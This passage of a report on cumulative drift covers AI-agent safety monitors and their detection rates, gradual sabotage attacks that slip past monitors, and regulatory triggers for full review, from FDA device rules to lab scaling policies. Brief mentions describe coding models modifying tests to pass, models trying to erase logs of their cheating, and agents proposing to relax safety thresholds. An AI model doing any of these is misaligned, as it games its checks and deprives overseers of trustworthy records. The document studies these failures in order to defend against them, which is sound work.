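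In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses past runs of similar tasks to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and it intervenes if that chance is too high. The researchers compared it with other monitors on 72 simulated runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

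| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| AI judge, latest action only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge, last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Running record | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The running record gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the monitor's own rules also defined what counted as a violation. Those rules could not inspect the content of an email, and they classed every run of the communication tasks as a violation, even though some of the emails may have been harmless.

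A longer history helps only if the monitor has something to compare it with. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a monitor compare an agent's actions so far with the task its user had authorised. It checked whether the agent had kept to its role, was still pursuing the goal, and had evidence for its claims. With the two larger models they tried, the monitor scored above 93 percent at detecting runs that departed from a normal one, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. At least 95.8 percent of normal runs raised no alarm.

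The monitor did much worse on runs that only appeared to stay on task, for example by continuing to check things after the work was done. Its median score on these runs was 18.2 percent. It did well when completion was visible on a computer screen and poorly when the task was reading and reasoning. AI judges without the task-specific comparison scored near zero on these runs, whether they saw one step or the full record.

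*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested the value of a comparison more directly. The monitors, all older models, had to decide whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. This can be impossible to judge from one conversation, because another customer's address looks like any other address. When Xu told the monitors to imagine how the conversation would have gone with different data in the system, they were right 50.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 90.0 percent when they received a real second run and a rule for comparing the two. Without the rule, even monitors that knew the correct value averaged 68.2 percent.

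But someone has to choose what to compare. A narrow rule that compared only the requested piece of information caught 99.7 percent of leaks in that piece and 1.4 percent of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A broad rule that flagged any difference caught 90.4 percent of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7 percent of clean replies, because a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

Each of these monitors followed a single task, but a deployment can drift for months. The closest evidence on longer histories comes from research on deliberate sabotage. Xu cites a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which adding a monitor that tracked suspicious build-up across pull requests cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93 to 47 percent. Monitors that only saw more of the accumulated changes helped much less. Unintended drift might be easier to detect because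 nobody is hiding it, or harder because no single change looks suspicious.

A team can also test the effect of a long history without judging every entry. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave the same stream of emails to agents with and without memory, and those with memory committed more safety violations. Because the emails changed over time, the researchers also saved copies of the agents' memories at different stages and ran the same fixed tests on each copy, which separated changes in the agents from changes in their inputs.

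### Rebuilding from the specification and outside review

A team can find changes that nobody remembers by building a second deployment from the original written requirements. The team runs both versions on the same tests, lists every difference in settings and behaviour, and asks someone to justify each one. This would have shown the retailer all four changes on one page, beside the $150,000 limit they were supposed to stay within.

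The team doesn't have to switch to the rebuilt version, which would lack useful repairs such as the fix for the false alarms in March. But replacing a system's accumulated history can stop some drift. In Şenol's experiment, models lost track of budgets and stock over long conversations, but they no longer collapsed early when they worked from a verified record of the current state.

Rebuilding can't remove a flaw in the original design. The Nimrod's hot air duct was part of its original design, and OpenAI's rebuilt service still contained an unknown vulnerability. Requirements also omit things that seemed too obvious to write down, so a rebuilt system may meet every requirement and still lack a protection that an experienced employee would have kept.

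Reviewers from outside the team can notice such omissions because they have not grown used to the current state. They should receive the original requirements before the team's explanations, or they may adopt the team's view of what is normal. They also need time and access. QinetiQ was independent of the Nimrod's designers, but it signed off their reports without reading them.

In Roy's system, another AI agent acts as the outside reviewer. It tries each new feature without knowing how the code works, following instructions that the code's author can't change. Roy puts the whole system's cost at about 38 cents per merged pull request, so outside review by AI can be cheap and frequent. But AI reviewers can miss flaws. Two leading models judged all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark sound, but a simple statistical test then revealed a bias that invalidated three of Xu's findings.

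### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

All four methods work only if the agent making the changes cannot alter the test, including the written requirements, the reference version, the test questions, the logs and the program that decides whether a change passes. An agent can weaken any of these without intending harm. Roy warns that coding models can focus so heavily on passing a test that they modify it.

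The agent can have permission to read a requirement and propose a new one, but not to put it into effect. AWS's example stores the reference policy and the list of forbidden actions separately from the files that developers edit. Logs need the same protection. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their cheating, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read.

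The table's ratings assume that this condition holds. An "unmeasured property" is one that no existing test or requirement covers. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, and control charts such as CUSUM are added to the table for comparison.

| Method | Steady loss | Harmful combination | Unmeasured property | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Good, once the total loss crosses a limit | Good if one rule covers all the parts | Poor, though AI testers may stumble on it | Writing rules and keeping them complete |
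| Ablation | Poor for single changes, better for groups | Good for pairs, poor for large groups | Poor | Many test runs |
| History-based monitors | Good if they compare with the original state | Fair | Poor | Full logs and false alarms |
| Rebuilding or outside review | Good | Fair, if reviewers consider the differences together | Fair, the best of the five | Expert time, so usually infrequent |
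| Control charts | Good with a fixed baseline | Poor until harm occurs | Poor | Waiting for enough readings |

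## Rules that make small changes trigger a full review

Testing the whole system protects a deployment only if someone is required to do it. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have long had rules for when a series of modest changes requires a new review of the whole product, and lawmakers and AI developers have begun to write their own. How well such a rule limits cumulative drift depends on the baseline that changes are measured against, what adds up towards the threshold for review, and who decides that a product has reached it.

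### A chain of 95 hip implants

In the United States, a company can sell many medical devices without proving that they are safe and effective. Instead, it files a *510(k)* submission showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The predicate may have entered the market the same way, so a chain of comparisons can run back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system.

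*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ancestry of the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, through a chain of 95 devices over more than five decades. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. British registry data later showed that about 13 percent of these implants needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

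Congress had meant high-risk devices like this one to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. The 1976 law let them use the equivalence route temporarily, but the exception still covered 19 types of device in December 2012. By 2012, more than 500,000 Americans had received a metal-on-metal hip, according to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012). The FDA closed the exception for these hips in 2016.

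The chain resembles the bio-creep that worries drug researchers, but it started from poor implants rather than a good one that slowly got worse. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from a professional society for regulatory staff, quotes the paper's finding that the chain traced back to three hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because so many patients needed repeat surgery. The ASR XL was also an untested combination of familiar parts, like the Nimrod's fuel system and hot air duct. Three of its features each resembled something in an earlier device but had never appeared together.

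Even a recalled device can serve as a predicate, or reference, for a new one, as long as neither the FDA nor a court forced it off the market (UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013)). This includes bad products that companies withdrew voluntarily.

Ardaugh and colleagues picked an implant that had already failed, so their work does not show how often long chains of comparisons produce bad devices. But it does show that the comparisons failed to reveal the ASR XL's high rate of repeat surgery, which was visible in an Australian registry after nine months of use.

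### How the FDA adds up changes to one device

The FDA is stricter when a manufacturer changes its own device. Under its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer compares each new version with the one in its most recent clearance, however many changes it has made since. It needs a new clearance once those changes together "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. Suppose a company lengthens the alarm delay on an infusion pump by one second in each of ten updates. At the tenth update, it has to assess a delay ten seconds longer than the one the FDA cleared.

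If the risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must file a new submission even when every routine test goes well. This helps with losses too small for a test to detect, as long as the assessment is sound.

The manufacturer makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning, and FDA inspectors can ask to see the file, but if it wrongly concludes that a device is below the threshold, no outsider checks before the change takes effect. The baseline stays fixed until the next clearance, which sets a new one and restarts the count.

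For AI software, the FDA can also approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the planned changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. Changes that follow the plan need no further submission. The FDA set out what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025.

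These plans grew out of the 2019 proposal that Feng and colleagues modelled, and the 2024 guidance addresses much of what went wrong in their simulations. Under it, manufacturers should test each new version against both the original and the last modified version, estimate the cumulative impact of all the planned changes, and explain how the changes affect one another. The FDA also asks how they will keep a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity. If a version misses the plan's criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must not release that version.

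Performance can still decline over several updates when each one is compared with both the previous version and the original. Suppose accuracy starts at 70 percent, rises to 85 percent, and then falls by 2 points in each of seven updates, to 71 percent. If the plan allows a 2-point loss from the previous version, all seven updates pass that comparison and still beat the original. An appendix to the guidance includes the question of how the manufacturer will compare performance with "previously validated versions". If that phrase means all such versions, the comparison would catch the decline.

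The FDA has also limited how far such changes can spread through a chain of predicates. A manufacturer that uses a competitor's device as its predicate must compare its product with that device as it was before any changes under the plan. This limit ends when the modified device receives a new clearance. The FDA then looks at the device's current performance but does not intend to re-examine whether the changes under the plan were adequate.

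Plans work best when a manufacturer can list its changes in advance, which may be hard for devices built on general-purpose language models. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, including how to monitor it after release.

### Derivative aircraft and the law after the 737 MAX

An aircraft manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply to amend the design's *type certificate*, the regulator's approval, instead of seeking a new one. Boeing brought the 737 MAX to market in 2017 under a certificate from 1967. In principle, a changed aircraft must meet today's safety standards. But the manufacturer can keep older standards for parts the change does not affect, if the FAA does not consider the change significant, or if the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA partly excused the MAX from newer rules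 on how an aircraft alerts its crew.

When the FAA decides whether a design change is significant, it must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones. A change is automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. But this rule mainly determines which standards apply. It did not require anyone to redo Boeing's assessment of MCAS after the March 2016 redesign, which took place during certification.

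The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, deals with that gap more directly. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, and must report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification to check whether a system has changed enough that it should count as new or unusual. It must also check assumptions about pilots' reactions before it lets a manufacturer approve critical design features on the FAA's behalf.

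A review milestone in mid-2016 might have caught the expansion of MCAS, since the system's limit on stabilizer movement had quadrupled. The review would still have depended on Boeing describing the system accurately, so the duty to disclose changes matters as much as the milestone.

The same law barred the FAA from certifying more airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were unfinished at the deadline, and Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

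### European rules for AI systems and models

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider specified them in advance. The FDA's plans work in much the same way.

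The Act defines a substantial modification as "a change", and the definition includes no method for adding several changes together. A provider could judge each of 20 updates harmless to compliance and never trigger a new assessment. If the combined effect of the updates broke a requirement, that would still be unlawful, because the system has to comply throughout, but nobody would have had to repeat the assessment that could reveal it. In many cases the provider carries out that assessment itself.

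These duties were originally set to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 or later. The retailer's refund system would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published that July, describes how developers of the most powerful models can meet them. Each signatory writes a report that explains why its model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to think that this justification has been materially undermined, for example by further training, access to new tools, a new use or a serious incident. If the cause is a planned change, the developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing it.

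A signatory also updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities have not changed. This approach handles drift better than the definition of a substantial modification does, because changes are judged against an argument about risk, and a new tool counts as much as new training. However, the developer decides whether its own argument still holds.

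### Counting computing power or months

Some AI developers have used numerical triggers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the *effective compute* of the last model to undergo one. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Four successive increases of 40 percent would have stayed just below this threshold, and a fifth would have crossed it. The policy also required an assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

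OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies replaced these numbers in 2025 with more general wording. OpenAI's 2025 version, for instance, covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, so the rule applies only once someone notices the gain. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite relies mainly on regular risk reports. Whether such revisions are themselves drift is a separate dispute, but they leave outsiders with fewer thresholds to check.

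Triggers based on training would not have helped the retailer, since none of its four changes involved any training.

A calendar trigger starts a review even if nobody noticed a relevant change, but it can be too slow. At the rate that Anthropic's main code repository reached in September 2026, six months would bring more than five million changes. A trigger that also counted changes to safeguards would start a review sooner when agents worked faster.

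### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have broadly similar laws without this requirement.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

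The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward that total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer is therefore audited partly against a document it can rewrite. If a company relaxed its framework slightly every year and followed each version, it could pass every audit. It would have to publish and justify each material modification, so outsiders could compare the latest version with the first. The developer also writes its own criteria for when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new public report.

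### Who decides that the threshold has been reached

The table compares the rules. Under most of them, the company that wants to make a change is also the first to decide whether the change needs a full review.

| Rule | Reference | What adds up | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance of a new device | An earlier device the maker chooses | Nothing | FDA |
| FDA rule on changed devices | Last cleared version | All changes since then | Manufacturer |
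| FDA pre-approved AI changes | Original and last modified versions | Planned changes | Manufacturer, within a plan the FDA approved |
| US rule on derivative aircraft | Certified design and its assumptions | Relevant earlier design changes | FAA |
| EU substantial modification | System as first assessed | Not specified | Provider |
| EU code of practice | Current justification of the risk | Changes to the model and its use, and time | Developer |
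| Anthropic's 2024 triggers | Last fully assessed model | Effective compute, months of improvements | Developer |
| Illinois audit | The law and the developer's framework | Time | Set by law |

Companies know their products best, which is a reason to let them decide whether a change needs a full review. But because they bear the cost of the review, they also have some reason to describe a change as smaller than it is, as Boeing had with MCAS.

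### Safety cases that reopen when an assumption fails

Another approach is to use measurements to decide when a review is needed. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes that developers link each claim in a safety case to evidence that software can check, and revise the case as the system changes. The paper borrows the *safety performance indicator* from standards for self-driving vehicles. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or no longer supported, and so is every conclusion that rests on it.

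The retailer could have written a safety case with the top claim that no single fault can cost more than $150,000. That claim depends on the refund limit, the timeout before refunds stop, and the number of refunds an hour. After the timeout rose to two hours in May, a $50 limit and 1,000 refunds an hour gave a worst case of $100,000. The claim would remain true only up to 1,500 refunds an hour, so the retailer could have used that number as the threshold for an indicator.

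Suppose a sale then pushes the rate to 1,600. Nobody has changed a setting, so a rule triggered by changes would not start a review. The indicator would mark the volume assumption as false, which would invalidate the top claim, because a fault could now cost $160,000. The retailer would have to shorten the timeout, lower the refund limit, or ask the managers to accept a larger loss. Until someone chose an option, the software could block further changes to any setting the claim depends on.

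An ordinary hourly alarm would show that refunds were unusually frequent, but not why that mattered. If the measurement is linked to a claim, staff can see which part of the argument has failed and which other settings they need to consider. Similarly, the danger from the Nimrod's hot duct might not have stayed unresolved in a long list of hazards if somebody had made the aircraft's permission to fly depend on resolving it.

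Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate their method on a template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities pose an acceptable risk, not on a deployment that drifted over months. They acknowledge that the original argument still has to be right. An indicator can monitor an assumption only if somebody wrote it down, and an agent might propose relaxing the indicator's threshold, as it might with any other setting.

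If software automatically rewrites the safety case to match each new version of the system, the case becomes a moving baseline. The retailer's case would have listed $150,000 in January and $400,000 in June, with up-to-date evidence for both. Software can update the evidence, but a person with authority over the risk should have to approve any change to the top claim.

### Does heavy review delay safety fixes?

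The main objection to all these rules is that a full review delays fixes, so a dangerous flaw stays in use while the review is under way. Under the FDA's guidance on changed devices, for example, a change made to reduce a known risk will probably need a new clearance, because a significant effect on safety counts whether it is good or bad. A manufacturer might decide that a modest improvement isn't worth a submission.

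Industry has successfully used a broader version of this objection. When the FDA issued new guidance on device changes in 2011, manufacturers said it would multiply submissions, and Congress made the agency withdraw it the next year, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Both complaints concern workload or access to new products, so they are weak evidence about how often review delays a repair.

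Regulators also let some urgent fixes through faster. The FDA said in draft guidance on software that updates that only strengthen cybersecurity will typically not need a new clearance, and neither will most changes that only return a device to its last cleared specifications (RAPS). A manufacturer that only adds a warning against using a device for certain patients can file a special submission that lets the warning take effect while the FDA reviews it. With pre-approved plans, regulators do part of the review before a flaw appears.

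An AI deployment can usually go further, because its operator can restore an earlier version, lower a limit or switch off a tool within minutes. A sensible rule would let changes that only restrict the system take effect at once, with a review afterwards. It could also allow other emergency repairs for a few days, but have them expire unless a full review approves them. The expiry date matters because temporary exceptions tend to last, as the one for high-risk medical devices did for decades.

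Exempting every "safety fix" from full review would let some dangerous changes through. Boeing added MCAS to correct the MAX's handling, and the retailer raised its alarm threshold so that staff would take alarms seriously. Each change addressed a real problem but also removed protection or added a hazard. The exemption should depend on how a change affects the safety margin, not on why someone proposed it.

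A cumulative trigger also leads to far fewer full reviews than a rule requiring one for every change. Suppose the retailer required a full review when the worst possible loss first passed $75,000, half of what it could bear. The March change would have gone through as usual, but the May change would have triggered a review. The reviewers would have learned that the company could afford a refund limit of only $75, a month before anyone proposed raising it to $200.
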